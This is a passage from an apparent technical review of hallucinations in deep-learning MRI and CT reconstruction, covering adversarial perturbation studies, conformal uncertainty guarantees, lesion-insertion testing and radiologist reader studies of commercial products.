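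They attacked two pretrained networks, a U-Net and the end-to-end VarNet, on fastMRI scans and compared the images made with and without the disturbance. The table gives the average PSNR between the two versions. A drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error.

| Network and scans | Plain reconstructions | Network outputs |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 55.6 dB | 34.2 dB |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 50.4 dB | 28.5 dB |
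| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 61.7 dB | 26.0 dB |
| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 50.7 dB | 31.7 dB |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 60.1 dB | 41.7 dB |

The plain reconstructions, which use no learned prior, were almost identical with and without the disturbance, while the network outputs changed much more. The damage often spread beyond the line, changing the shape of a knee joint or adding false grooves to a brain.

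The researchers then tried to detect the attack by comparing each network output with a TV reconstruction of the same data. PSNR, SSIM and a third error measure gave nearly the same range of scores for disturbed and undisturbed scans. A hospital therefore could not catch such errors with a simple threshold on these scores.

The limit of 0.000001 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scanner's numbers. The same is true of the researchers' main sign of success, a remaining mismatch with the target of about 0.00000001 or less. Their other evidence is average scores and selected pictures, and they don't report how often a radiologist would notice the line or be misled by it.

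These results look worse for networks than those of Genzel and colleagues, and several differences between the studies could explain why. Genzel and colleagues added noise during training, and they designed disturbances to maximize total error rather than to insert a detail. Their main knee test sampled frequencies along radial lines. When they switched to the parallel lines of the fastMRI challenge, worst-case disturbances caused more visible artifacts in both a network and TV minimization, although the source images also differed.

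### What a worst case says about ordinary noise

Buğday and colleagues optimized every disturbance in their experiment to cause a hallucination, so it does not show, as they conclude, that hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone. Suppose that a scan consists of 10,000 recorded numbers and that one particular pattern of changes to them would create a false lesion. Random noise spreads its strength over all 10,000 directions, so typically only about 1/√10,000, or 1%, of its length lies along that pattern. The chance that 5% or more does is less than one in a million.

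The knee results above show the same gap, where the worst disturbance found increased the error about 15 to 18 times as much as random noise of the same size, for TV minimization as well as the networks.

Many different patterns may be harmful, and random noise can contain one of them. Gottschling and colleagues drew 100 random noise patterns for Deep MRI and chose the one with the worst effect, which produced a false dark area. The same thing happened when they chose the worst of 20 new patterns, and again when they drew only one.

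A worst-case search can therefore show that a failure is possible and compare two systems under the same limit. It cannot give a failure rate, and a search that finds no failure does not prove that a system is safe, since it may have missed the worst disturbance. To estimate a rate, a tester can add random noise at the scanner's measured level, many times per scan, and count the outputs that gain or lose a structure. This test also works on a closed product, whereas the searches described here need access to the network's internal calculations.

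### Does training with noise help?

Genzel and colleagues recommend adding fresh random noise to the measurements during training. In one experiment with handwritten digits, a network trained without it broke down when the worst-case disturbance reached about 15% of the measurement, while the same design trained with noise did not. They suspect this weakness comes from a common shortcut, in which developers delete data from a full scan to make the training input and use the full scan's image as the correct answer. The remaining data then fit that image exactly, noise included, so training never exposes the network to a mismatch between the two.

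Iagaru and colleagues reply that training with noise does not protect against hallucinations. Their stability theorem implies that a method can give the same realistic answer every time and still be wrong.

The two groups describe different failures, and both can occur with the earlier instrument that records x₁ + 0.99x₂. Its readings for the flat patch and the edge differ by only 0.4. A network trained without noise can learn to tell them apart, but noise of 0.4 may then turn one reading into the other. If the developer adds noise of that size during training, the two patches produce overlapping readings, and the network may learn to return the more common flat patch for all of them. Small disturbances would then no longer change the output, but the network would miss every edge.

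Training with noise fixes the first failure and can make the second more consistent. It may also push the network towards a blurred average, which is less accurate but does not look like a real original. Iagaru and colleagues accept that this loss of accuracy could prevent hallucinations. Developers should therefore train with realistic noise but still test for lost features.

### Changing the scanner, anatomy, protocol or population

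After approving a system, a hospital may install a new scanner, change scanner settings or start treating different patients. *Patch-Based Diffusion for Data-Efficient, Radiologist-Preferred MRI Reconstruction* (2025) warns that a prior trained on one body part, disease or type of contrast may not work well on another. In the CT test by Kc and colleagues, even using a different image filter raised the share of flagged patches by about three quarters.

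A change that should improve a network's output, such as taking more measurements, can make it worse. Antun and colleagues gave five of their networks more measurements than in training. Only Deep MRI improved as an older method would, while one network stayed about the same and three got worse. Some scanners let the operator choose the amount of sampling for each scan, so a tester should try every setting the product allows, including the slower and supposedly safer ones.

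The tumour experiment by Tricard and colleagues gives the clearest numbers for a change of population. They trained on tumour-free slices, set the alarm thresholds on healthy scans, and kept those thresholds fixed for patients with tumours. The eight unmodified methods detected an average of 20.2% of tumours, compared with 44.1% with anchoring. Some of that gain may come from how anchoring accounts for noise. In one example, the tumour was visible in the averaged image but the unmodified method's score was too low to trigger an alarm, so the 20.2% is not the share of tumours that a radiologist would see.

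A prior can work on scans from an unfamiliar protocol. *On the Utility of Foundation Models for Fast MRI* used a prior from knee scans with fat suppression, a setting that darkens fat, to reconstruct scans without it. A torn meniscus was clearer than with conventional processing, but this single example does not show that priors usually work under a new protocol.

Test results are easier to interpret when only one thing changes at a time. Bhadra and colleagues' test on children changed both the age group and the scanners. Testing adults on the new scanner and children on the old one would separate the two effects. An untrained method should also process the same scans, since some may be harder for any method to reconstruct.

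### A test plan for inserted features

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a system erases small bright lesions in the brain's white matter. It could proceed as follows:

1. Define the feature before testing, including its size, contrast and location.
2. Collect full scans from 300 patients whose data played no part in training. Insert one lesion into each, varying its shape and position within the definition.
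3. Have a radiologist confirm that each lesion looks real and is visible in the full image.
4. Simulate the fast measurement from the altered image, including noise. Adding the lesion to the finished output would not test the system.
5. Restore each scan with the settings that users will have.
6. Count a lesion as lost if it keeps less than a set share of its contrast with the surrounding tissue, such as half.
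7. Restore the same 300 scans without the lesions and count any that appear anyway.

Suppose that the system loses none of the 300. If its true loss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the upper 95% limit on the loss rate is about 1%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of features. The same method gives limits for other results:

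| Features inserted | Features lost | Upper 95% limit on the loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the 300 results are independent. Putting ten lesions into each of 30 patients would give less information, because a system that preserves one lesion in a brain is likely to preserve the next. If the results within a patient had a correlation of 0.5, the 300 lesions would be worth only about 55 independent ones, and the limit would rise to about 5%. Scoring errors would also raise the limit, from 1% to about 1.2% if the scoring overlooked one loss in five.

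When a lesion disappears from the reconstructed image, the tester should check how much the lesion changed the simulated measurement. If the change is smaller than the noise, a better network is unlikely to recover the lesion reliably, and the hospital needs a slower or more sensitive scan. If the change is well above the noise, the system has discarded usable evidence.

The 1% limit applies only to lesions like those inserted. Antun and colleagues suggest that a network that recovers their letters and symbols will probably recover other details of the same size, but a faint lesion has much less contrast than a letter. A hospital concerned about five kinds of abnormality would need to insert 300 of each to get the same limit. If it split 300 insertions equally among them and none were lost, the limit for each kind would be about 5%.

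## Giving uncertainty a statistical guarantee

An insertion test can bound how often a system loses one kind of lesion, but a radiologist also needs to know which parts of today's scan to doubt. If a system's output varies randomly between runs, the hospital can run it several times on the same input and map where the results differ. This map has no known error rate. Conformal calibration can provide one using cases where the truth is known, but the rate is an average and may not hold for a particular patient or a rare disease.

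### Mapping where repeated outputs disagree

Posterior sampling draws each output at random, so a tester can restore one input 20 times, calculate each pixel's standard deviation across the outputs, and display the results as a map. High values show where the input and the prior together do not fully determine the content.

In the two-pixel example, suppose flat patches and edges are equally common. For a reading of 100, about half the samples will be (50, 50) and half (90, 10), so each pixel has a standard deviation of about 20. But if edges are rare, a small number of samples may all be flat, and the map will show no disagreement.

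More samples would fix that, but they cannot fix a wrong prior. A network trained only on flat patches returns (50, 50) every time, so when the true object is an edge, the map shows complete agreement on a wrong answer. Iagaru and colleagues raise this objection to methods that treat variance as a hallucination score, arguing that a hallucination can look like a high-confidence feature unless the samples stay within the true range of images. Disagreement between samples is therefore more informative than agreement, although the samples may differ only in harmless texture.

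A tester with reference images can check whether the spread of the samples is about right. According to *Bregman geometry-aware split Gibbs sampling for Bayesian Poisson inverse problems* (2025), a method is perfectly calibrated if its intervals contain the true value at their stated rate, for example 90% of the time for 90% intervals. The paper also describes a coverage map, which shows the lowest level at which each pixel's interval includes the true value. If a cluster of pixels needs a 99% interval, the samples mostly agreed on something false there.

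Many methods have failed this kind of check. Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024), in *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, found that the reported probabilities broadly matched long-run frequencies in a few cases, but existing methods generally could not give reliable uncertainty estimates. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) compared several newer diffusion methods that fill in missing readings from a calorimeter, an instrument that measures the energy of particles. DDNM was well calibrated. DDRM's intervals contained the true value too rarely even though its accuracy was competitive, so accuracy alone does not show that a method's intervals are reliable.

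### Setting a threshold from known cases

Conformal calibration measures the system's errors on cases where the truth is known and uses them to set a limit on the error in the next case. It does not require the samples or the prior to be right.

Suppose a hospital has 99 scans with reference images, none of which the developer used in training. For each one, it records a score, such as the largest error in a region of interest. It is willing to let the limit fail in 10% of cases. Harris (2026), in *Flow-Based Conformal Predictive Distributions*, gives the standard rule, which is to sort the n scores and take the one at position

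k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

where α is the allowed failure rate. Here k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 14 grey levels, the hospital can state that the largest error in the region will be at most 14 grey levels in at least 90% of new cases.

The proof works by counting. Suppose the new scan's unknown score is ranked with the other 99. If the new scan is the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 positions. It exceeds the threshold only if it is in the top ten, which has a probability of 10%. The proof doesn't depend on how the system works, so a poor system gets the same guarantee, but with a higher threshold, perhaps 60 grey levels, which may be too high to be useful.

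The condition that the new scan is no different in kind from the other 99 is called exchangeability. If someone shuffled all 100 scans, it should be impossible to tell which one was new. A new scanner or a new mix of patients breaks this condition. So does taking all 99 scans from three patients, because scans from one patient resemble each other more than they resemble another patient's.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. A hospital that happens to collect 99 easy scans will set its threshold too low. If no scores are tied, the true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for sets of 99 cases and about 1 point for sets of 999.

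How useful the guarantee is depends on the choice of score. The method in *Image-to-Image Regression* gives every pixel an interval and limits the share of pixels whose true value lies outside it. A 10% limit allows 10,240 such pixels in a scan of 320 by 320 pixels, enough for 284 false lesions of 6 by 6 pixels.

### Marking the part of an image to trust

In *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformalized Generative Models*, Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025) divide an enlarged photograph into a region to trust and a region to doubt. Their guarantee concerns the fidelity error, the largest local difference between the output and the original in the trusted region. If that region includes a wrong letter on a sign, an accurate sky does not lower the error.

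The method works with any generative model, even one that a company offers only through an online interface:

1. Generate several outputs for each input and calculate how much they vary around each pixel. Smooth this map so that an edge displaced by a pixel or two does not count as a major disagreement.
2. Choose a cutoff and trust every pixel whose variation is no higher.
3. In each of n calibration images, find the fidelity error.
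4. Add up the errors, add 3, and divide by n + 1.
5. Use the highest cutoff for which the result is at most α, the allowed error.

The 3 is the largest value the difference measure can take. Adding it allows for the worst possible error on the new image. It also means that an allowed error of 0.1 would require at least 29 calibration images, even if every one of them had zero error.

The theorem assumes that the calibration images and the new image are independent draws from the same distribution, though exchangeability is enough. It then guarantees that

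E[largest difference in the trusted region of the new image] ≤ α

where E is the average over all random choices of the calibration images and the new image. The theorem holds however badly the variation map predicts errors. If the samples often agree on false detail, the calibration errors will be large even at low cutoffs, and the trusted region will shrink, possibly to nothing.

Adame and colleagues tested the method on SinSR, a diffusion model, using 1,600 photographs for calibration and 400 for evaluation. They measured differences both by pixel colours and by areas that people had marked as different from the original.

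| Allowed error (α) | Area trusted, pixel differences | Area trusted, differences marked by people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 57% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 50% |

When fidelity error was measured by pixel differences, the method marked whole images as trustworthy at an allowed error of 0.2, because their average error was already 0.14. A developer could therefore advertise a guarantee that doesn't exclude any part of an image.

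The human markings give a more meaningful guarantee. A marked pixel counts as 1 and any other as 0, so the fidelity error is 1 if the trusted region contains any marked difference. An average error of at most 0.1 means at most one image in ten will have a marked difference in its trusted region. But the method had to exclude 73% of the average image to meet this limit, and people had to mark the calibration images.

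A large commercial model may have seen some of the calibration photographs in training, which would make its errors on them smaller than on new photographs. Adame and colleagues prove that the limit then rises from α to at most α(n + 1)/(m + 1), where n is the number of calibration photographs and m is the number the model has not seen. If the model had seen 20 of 99 photographs, a limit of 0.1 would become 0.125. The developer has to know, or safely overestimate, how many the model saw.

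Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution*, found that these masks hid too much of the image in video from inside the body. With the limit set at a PSNR of 22 decibels (an error of about 20 grey levels), the masks covered almost all of it. Their alternative limits the share of bad pixels that the mask misses. A small network predicts the error at each pixel, and calibration sets the cutoff for masking. This method adds almost no delay, whereas repeated sampling would be too slow for live surgery.

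They tested the method on two surgical tasks and one diagnostic task. When allowed to miss 5% of the bad pixels, it missed 4.6% to 5.3% of them at the 22-decibel level, and the masks covered only 4.0% to 10.0% of the average image. These masks are far more usable, but the guarantee is weaker because it pools the bad pixels from all images. The missed 5% could all belong to one blood vessel that the system drew in the wrong place.

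### Scoring patterns instead of pixels

*CHEM* applies conformal calibration to patterns, which are closer to what people mean by detail than single pixels are. A wavelet transform represents an image as a sum of small patterns of different sizes and positions, each with a coefficient for its strength. Shearlets are similar but also vary in direction, so they suit edges.

For each coefficient, the method starts with a rough error range and adjusts it on calibration images until it reaches the desired coverage, a procedure called conformalized quantile regression. In the experiments, the final interval was meant to contain the true coefficient 99% of the time. The hallucination score is the distance by which the truth falls outside:

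score = |output − truth| − radius of the interval

with negative values set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. If the output has a coefficient of 0.9, the truth is 0.2 and the radius is 0.3, the score is 0.4. The average over all coefficients and test images gives the score for the system.

Wavelets help because they concentrate a structured error in a few coefficients. An error of total size 10 (the square root of the sum of squares) spread over four coefficients must reach at least 5 in one of them, while the same error spread over 100 coefficients might not exceed 1 in any. Ignoring noise, only the concentrated error is certain to exceed a radius of 2.

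The score requires the true image, so it is useful for testing a system but not for warning a user. It is also better at finding errors that are unusual for the system than errors it makes regularly. A system that regularly invents texture will have large calibration errors and therefore wide intervals, so further invention of the same kind may score zero.

The first experiment tested three networks on deblurring telescope images of galaxies. U-Net had 7.8 million parameters, SUNet had 99 million, and Learnlets, a network built on learned wavelet-like filters, had only 21,673. When trained to minimize squared error, U-Net produced visible false textures, and the score flagged them. The other two showed no noticeable hallucinations. Learnlets had about the same mean squared error as U-Net but a much better hallucination score.

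Longer training could also increase hallucination. After a certain point, U-Net's training loss kept falling while its hallucination score rose, and SUNet showed the same pattern after about 200 passes through the data. A developer who stops training only when the loss stops improving may therefore choose a version that hallucinates more than an earlier one.

The second experiment enlarged ordinary photographs fourfold. Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS) appeared to do well on mean squared error, but some of its images had very high hallucination scores. The Reconstruct Anything Model (RAM) looked worse on squared error but was among the best on hallucination.

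This comparison uses little data. The calibration set was 200 patches from 50 photographs, and the test set was 50 patches. If all 200 patches were used to set the final intervals, the 99% rule selects the second-largest error for each coefficient, and one unusual patch could change that value considerably. Patches from the same photograph are also not independent, and 50 independent photographs would be too few for a 99% guarantee.

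The researchers also compared their wavelet and shearlet maps, which are designed to isolate individual structures, with two other maps. On one galaxy image, a map of pixel intervals spread over an effective 98% of the area and a null-space map over 46%, while the wavelet maps covered 1.5% to 2.7%. A small flagged area is easier to inspect, but it is not necessarily the right one. The wavelet maps and the null-space map shared only about 6% to 10% of their top 1% of pixels. That is well above the 1% expected by chance, but an expert would still inspect mostly different places depending on which map they used.

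### Why U-shaped networks might hallucinate

U-Net and its relatives first compress an image into a coarse summary and then expand it again, with shortcuts that carry detail across. *CHEM* explains their hallucinations through a limit on their error. For images with t pixels and m + 1 pixels per side, some network of this shape achieves an error of at most

C₁ω(2/m) + C₂/m + C₃t³ / (LK log(K/L))^(1/t)

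Here ω(2/m) is the most that the scene's brightness can change over about one pixel, L and K grow with the network's depth and number of parameters, and the C's are constants. The first two terms come from representing a continuous scene with a limited number of pixels, and a larger network does not reduce them. The last term shrinks as the network grows, but extremely slowly. For a 64 by 64 pixel image, doubling the quantity in brackets reduces this term by about 0.017%.

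A companion theorem gives a lower limit on error, so no network of a fixed size can be accurate on every possible input. The paper connects these limits to hallucination by proving that when a system is confidently wrong, its hallucination score must be at least a certain share of its total error.

This is a weak explanation of the failures people see. The factor t³ is about 69 billion for the same small image, so the upper limit is far too loose to predict a real network's error. The theorem also assumes that the correct output varies smoothly with the input, which according to the paper is not true of ill-posed problems. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the null space. Network size also doesn't explain the galaxy results, in which the smallest network hallucinated less than one with 359 times as many parameters.

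### What an average can hide

A guarantee of 90% coverage says nothing about which 10% of cases fail. Suppose 1,000 patients have scans and 20 of them, or 2%, have a certain condition. The following result satisfies the guarantee:

| Patients | Number | Error within the limit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Without the condition | 980 | 900 | 91.8% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

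The system that always returns the flat patch fails in this way. If 2% of patches are edges, a calibration set of 99 patches will almost always give it a threshold of zero. Coverage is then 98%, above the guaranteed level, even though the system erases every edge.

Even a calibration set that happens to contain nobody with the condition can give a valid 90% guarantee for patients overall.

The same problem applies to regions. A limit on the average error over a whole scan can hold even if the brainstem is wrong in every patient. Adame and colleagues avoid this by controlling the largest error in each image, but they still average over images, so small errors on many easy photographs can offset very large errors on a few others.

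A hospital therefore should not tell a patient that their scan has a 90% chance of being accurate. The figure describes a procedure applied to many patients, and this patient's scan may show signs of belonging to a harder group. The half-diameter bound does apply to a single input and needs no calibration cases, but it is not an upper limit on the error.

### Calibrating by group

One remedy is to calibrate each group separately. A hospital could set one threshold for adults and another for children, or one for each scanner. The guarantee then holds within each group, but each group needs its own calibration cases. Under Harris's rule, 90% coverage requires at least nine cases per group, because with fewer the threshold would fall beyond the largest score available.

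| Coverage wanted | Fewest cases from the group | Patients needed on average if 2% belong to it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 450 |
| 95% | 19 | 950 |
| 99% | 99 | 4,950 |

These are bare minimums. With nine cases, the threshold is the worst score of the nine, which may be too high to be useful. A group of 99 cases would give a steadier threshold at 90%, but finding them would require full reference scans of about 4,950 patients.

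Grouping patients by disease is harder than grouping them by age or scanner type, because doctors often need the scan to find out whether a patient has the disease. The hospital can still calibrate on confirmed cases and apply the most cautious group's threshold to everyone. This protects each group at the stated level, but healthy patients will get wider error limits or smaller trusted regions. It also protects only the groups the hospital defined.

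### Keeping the guarantee when conditions change

If the mix of patients changes but scans within each group stay the same, the hospital can give more weight to the calibration cases that have become more common. Suppose it calibrated on 90 adults and 10 children and now sees equal numbers of each. Each child must count nine times as much as each adult, and the 100 cases then provide only about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. Reweighting cannot help with a new scanner whose images are unlike any in the calibration set.

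Another option is to keep updating the threshold. *CARM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on systems that enlarge daily environmental maps, including maps of chlorophyll in the South China Sea. It compares an adaptive version with a mask calibrated once with Adame and colleagues' method and left unchanged. The adaptive version receives the true map seven days late and becomes more cautious if recent errors have exceeded the target too often. It combines four updating rules that react at different speeds.

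| Chlorophyll maps, target error 0.10 | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the daily largest errors | 0.0989 | 0.0737 |
| Days above the target | 43.5% | 9.4% |
| Seven-day averages above the target | 47.3% | 1.2% |
| Area trusted | 57.5% | 41.7% |

The original theorem limits only the average, which stayed below 0.10. So although Zhang and colleagues present the 43.5% as a failure of fixed calibration under changing conditions, it mainly shows how much an average guarantee allows even when it holds. Their sea-surface temperature test gives clearer evidence of a broken guarantee. The average for one network was 0.212, more than twice the target, and updating reduced it to 0.151, still above the target.

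Most of the benefit came from updating, not from combining the four rules. When each rule was used alone, the error exceeded the target on 9.5% to 10.4% of chlorophyll days, hardly more than with the combination. The long-run guarantee assumes that the most cautious threshold available keeps the error well below the target every day. Even then, the error can exceed the target on individual days, especially after a sudden change.

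For satellite maps, the ground truth may become available a week later without extra work. A hospital would have to obtain it by giving some patients both a full scan and a fast one for as long as it uses the system. If it cannot keep doing this, it can collect a new calibration set after each change of scanner, software or protocol, and withdraw the old guarantee until the new one is ready.

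## Testing whether restored scans support correct diagnoses

A restored scan can contain false detail and still help clinicians. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a small tumour. Radiologists find 80 of the tumours and raise 60 false alarms when they read noisy conventional images. With restored images, they find 90 and raise 45 false alarms, 5 of them because the system invented a spot. More patients get the right diagnosis with the restored images, despite those five errors.

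A system may also remove a faint tumour along with the noise, leaving a clean image that makes the radiologist more confident in a wrong diagnosis. Even real detail can mislead, for example if the system makes old damage so conspicuous that it looks recent.

Neither pixel error nor opinions about image quality can show which effect is larger. The European Society of Radiology's *Complexities of deep learning based undersampled MR image reconstruction* warns that evaluations "may mistake perceived image quality for diagnostic value". In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, for instance, four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of conventional and accelerated MRI sequences from 26 patients, without knowing which was which. Ratings of how much they liked the images cannot show whether they would have missed a lesion.

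The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported on a larger study by Altmann and colleagues, which included 211 people, 79 of them with strokes. The accelerated images scored higher for overall quality and diagnostic confidence. But a convincing false structure could also raise confidence, which helps only when the diagnosis is right.

### How a reader study works

A reader study tests diagnoses directly:

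1. Choose patients with and without the disease, ideally consecutive patients like those the product will serve.
2. Establish each patient's diagnosis from evidence other than the images under test.
3. Make two images of each patient, one with the new method and one with the method it would replace.
4. Have several clinicians read every image without knowing the method or the diagnosis. Show them the two versions of a patient's scan in separate sessions, so that they don't remember the first.
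5. Ask them to mark each suspected lesion and rate how sure they are.
6. Score their answers against the established diagnoses.

The second step matters most for hallucinations, because if the restored image also served as the reference, an invented lesion would count as real and a reader who reported it would be marked correct. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (2025), Asari, Yasaka and colleagues had two people establish the diagnoses using earlier and later scans, other types of MRI image and medical records. *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images* (2025), a study of tiny brain bleeds by the same group, used a separate MRI sequence as the reference.

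Blinding readers to which scans were restored matters because they may expect the new method to be better. Ursprung, Agrotis and colleagues (2025), in *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, reviewed 33 studies and judged one to be at high risk of bias because its readers saw both versions side by side and knew which was which. What a reader notices in one version can also influence what they see in the other. But blinding is never perfect, because an experienced radiologist may recognize the smooth look of a restored image.

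Researchers can carry out the third step in two ways. They can reconstruct the same raw data twice, which isolates the effect of the software but doesn't show what a hospital loses by scanning faster. Measuring that loss requires scanning each patient twice, and some differences will then come from movement between the scans.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients, or of lesions, that a reader finds. A false positive is a report of disease where there is none. A reader can raise sensitivity by reporting more suspicions, but this also adds false positives. Researchers therefore often use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which combines the two across every possible cutoff for reporting disease. The AUC equals the chance that a diseased patient gets a higher rating than a healthy one, with ties counting as half.

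For example, a radiology resident in a stroke study rated 50 patients with strokes and 50 without, which makes 2,500 possible pairs. On the conventional images, the patient with the stroke had the higher rating in 1,764 pairs, and the two ratings were equal in 606:

AUC = (1,764 + 606/2) / 2,500 = 0.827

Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

### New artifacts in a commercial MRI product

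Deep Resolve Boost is a neural network that turns raw MRI data into images. Its maker, Siemens Healthineers, offers three strengths of noise removal and advertises much faster scans "without compromising image resolution" (*Deep Resolve Boost*). *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology* (Hakim, Rohner and colleagues, 2026) compared standard scans with accelerated scans made using the product.

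Iagaru and colleagues quote the main results, in which overall quality was better or unchanged in 95.7% of the accelerated sequences. But 84.8% had new artifacts, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter, and artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. The anatomy was also less clear in the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum. If the percentages refer to the same set of sequences, at least 80.5% had a new artifact with no loss of overall quality, so a single quality score would have missed nearly all of these problems.

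Some of the artifacts could have affected a diagnosis. In two patients, the accelerated images had less noise and looked slightly better overall, but showed new marks in the temporal lobes that resembled disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed that there were no lesions.

These figures include artifacts that nobody would mistake for anatomy, so they don't establish how often hallucinations occur in MRI, although Iagaru and colleagues cite them as evidence that hallucinations are not rare. The accelerated and standard images also came from different acquisitions, so a new artifact could come from patient movement, blood flow or the faster sampling itself. The hallucination rate could even be higher than 84.8%, because someone looking for artifacts may not notice that a real lesion has disappeared.

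Commercial MRI products typically shorten scans by a factor of two to four. Invented and erased lesions are probably rare at that level, although few studies have looked for them carefully. The results for Deep Resolve Boost are compatible with this, since artifacts can be common even when convincing false lesions are rare. The risk grows with acceleration, and at very high acceleration factors even large tumours can fade from the image.

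Radiologists compare several sequences and neighbouring slices, which can help them catch false lesions because a lesion that appears in only one of them looks suspicious. The false marks in the temporal lobes came to light this way. This safeguard is weaker if a hospital accelerates every sequence with the same network, which might make similar errors in each. It also works less well for missing lesions than for added ones, because missing lesions are easier to overlook.

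### Brain metastases: fewer false positives

The metastasis study by Asari and colleagues provides evidence of benefit. It compared two Canon products on the same raw data from 47 patients, 21 of whom had a total of 117 metastases. Both products use deep learning to reduce noise, and the newer one also increases resolution. The scanner measured a grid of 256 by 256 frequencies, and the newer product produced images of 768 by 768 pixels. At least eight ninths of the frequencies in the final image therefore lay outside the measured grid, and the network could have invented small spots when filling them in.

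Three readers looked for metastases in two sessions at least a week apart. The researchers scored the readers with a figure of merit that resembles the AUC but also accounts for where each mark is placed. It is roughly the chance that a reader rates a real lesion as more suspicious than every false mark on another scan.

| Average or total for the three readers | Older product | Newer product |
|---|---|---|
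| Mean figure of merit | 0.797 | 0.842 |
| Metastases found, out of 351 chances | 273 | 280 |
| False positives | 332 | 244 |

The readers found only seven more metastases in total, and one reader found three fewer. None of the individual changes in sensitivity was statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the 27% drop in false positives. If the newer product often invented metastases, one would expect false positives to rise.

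The paper also reports false positives per patient, and these figures don't match the totals. The first reader's 72 false positives would be about 1.5 per patient, but the paper gives 0.53. Both sets of figures fall for all three readers, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. The per-patient drop was significant for only one reader.

The evidence for the overall gain is also fairly weak. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in the figure of merit runs from 0.002 to 0.088, so the true gain could be almost nothing. The sensitivity figures depend heavily on how well the software handled three patients' scans, because those patients had 54 of the 117 metastases.

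Both products use neural networks, so the study cannot show whether either is better than a reconstruction without one. A spot that both products invented would not count against the newer one in the comparison. Even if the newer product had invented no lesions in the 26 patients without metastases, the upper 95% limit on the share of such patients with an invented lesion would be about 11%.

### Stroke: residents improved and neuroradiologists did worse

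In *Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested ClariCT.AI, a commercial program that removes noise from CT images. They chose 100 emergency patients with suspected stroke, 50 of whom had one. The independent diagnosis came from a diffusion-weighted MRI done within a day of the CT scan, which shows recent strokes much more clearly than CT. The researchers reconstructed each CT scan twice, once with the program and once with a conventional method. Two residents and two neuroradiologists then rated the probability of a recent stroke from 1 (no lesion) to 5 (definite).

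All four readers preferred the deep-learning images, rating their quality 4.02 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.23 for the conventional images, but the readers' diagnoses did not all improve. In the table, a rating of 3 or more counts as a suspected stroke, and each cell gives the conventional result followed by the deep-learning result.

| Reader | Strokes suspected, out of 50 | False positives, out of 50 | AUC |
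|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 34 → 39 | 2 → 8 | 0.827 → 0.871 |
| Resident 2 | 36 → 44 | 1 → 7 | 0.861 → 0.904 |
| Neuroradiologist 1 | 45 → 42 | 5 → 13 | 0.927 → 0.875 |
| Neuroradiologist 2 | 45 → 44 | 7 → 18 | 0.894 → 0.839 |

The residents' average AUC rose from 0.844 to 0.888, while the neuroradiologists' fell from 0.911 to 0.857. Every reader had more false positives with the new images. The residents made up for this by finding more strokes, but the neuroradiologists had already found most of them on the conventional images.

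The results depend on the cutoff. When only ratings of 4 or 5 count as a suspected stroke, the second neuroradiologist found 35 strokes with the new images and 26 with the conventional ones, but also raised 11 false alarms instead of 3. Half of the patients in the study had strokes, and the false alarms would matter more in a group where fewer do. Among 1,000 patients with 100 strokes, the same rates would give 70 correct alarms and 198 false ones with the new images, compared with 52 and 54 with the conventional images. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens after an alarm, because an extra MRI scan is much less harmful than unnecessary treatment.

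Kim, Hwang and colleagues suspect that the program made old damage from poor blood flow easier to see, and that the neuroradiologists mistook it for a recent stroke. In one 79-year-old woman, all four readers saw no recent stroke on the conventional image, but rated the new image 3 or 4. MRI scans within half an hour and four days later showed no recent stroke. If their explanation is right, real detail misled the readers, rather than hallucinations. To test this, the researchers would need to have readers mark what looked suspicious and then check whether MRI showed old damage in the same place.

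The study is too small to establish that experience determines who benefits. No single reader's change in AUC was statistically significant. The group changes were significant (p = 0.002 for the residents and p = 0.034 for the neuroradiologists), but each group had only two readers. The two residents improved by almost the same amount, which probably made their group result look more certain than it was. The neuroradiologists' result would not have been significant if the researchers had applied a standard Bonferroni correction for the six AUC comparisons.

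The readers also worked without information about symptoms, which could have helped them distinguish a new stroke from old damage. All the patients came from one hospital. The researchers excluded those with bleeding or tumours, so the study does not show how the program affects the diagnosis of those conditions.

The study does show that better-looking images can come with more false alarms. Kim, Hwang and colleagues recommend that experienced readers view the conventional image alongside the new one. This doesn't require a second scan, because both images come from the same raw data.

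### Evidence from other studies

Reviews of the wider literature are cautiously positive about diagnosis, but the studies they cover are small. Ursprung and colleagues reviewed 33 prostate MRI studies, of which 25 covered T2-weighted images, a standard type for showing anatomy. Only six of these examined a clinical task, such as finding cancer. Readers mostly made comparable diagnoses from conventional and deep-learning images, but the evidence was mixed on whether they could tell that a cancer had spread beyond the prostate. The median test group had 46 people.

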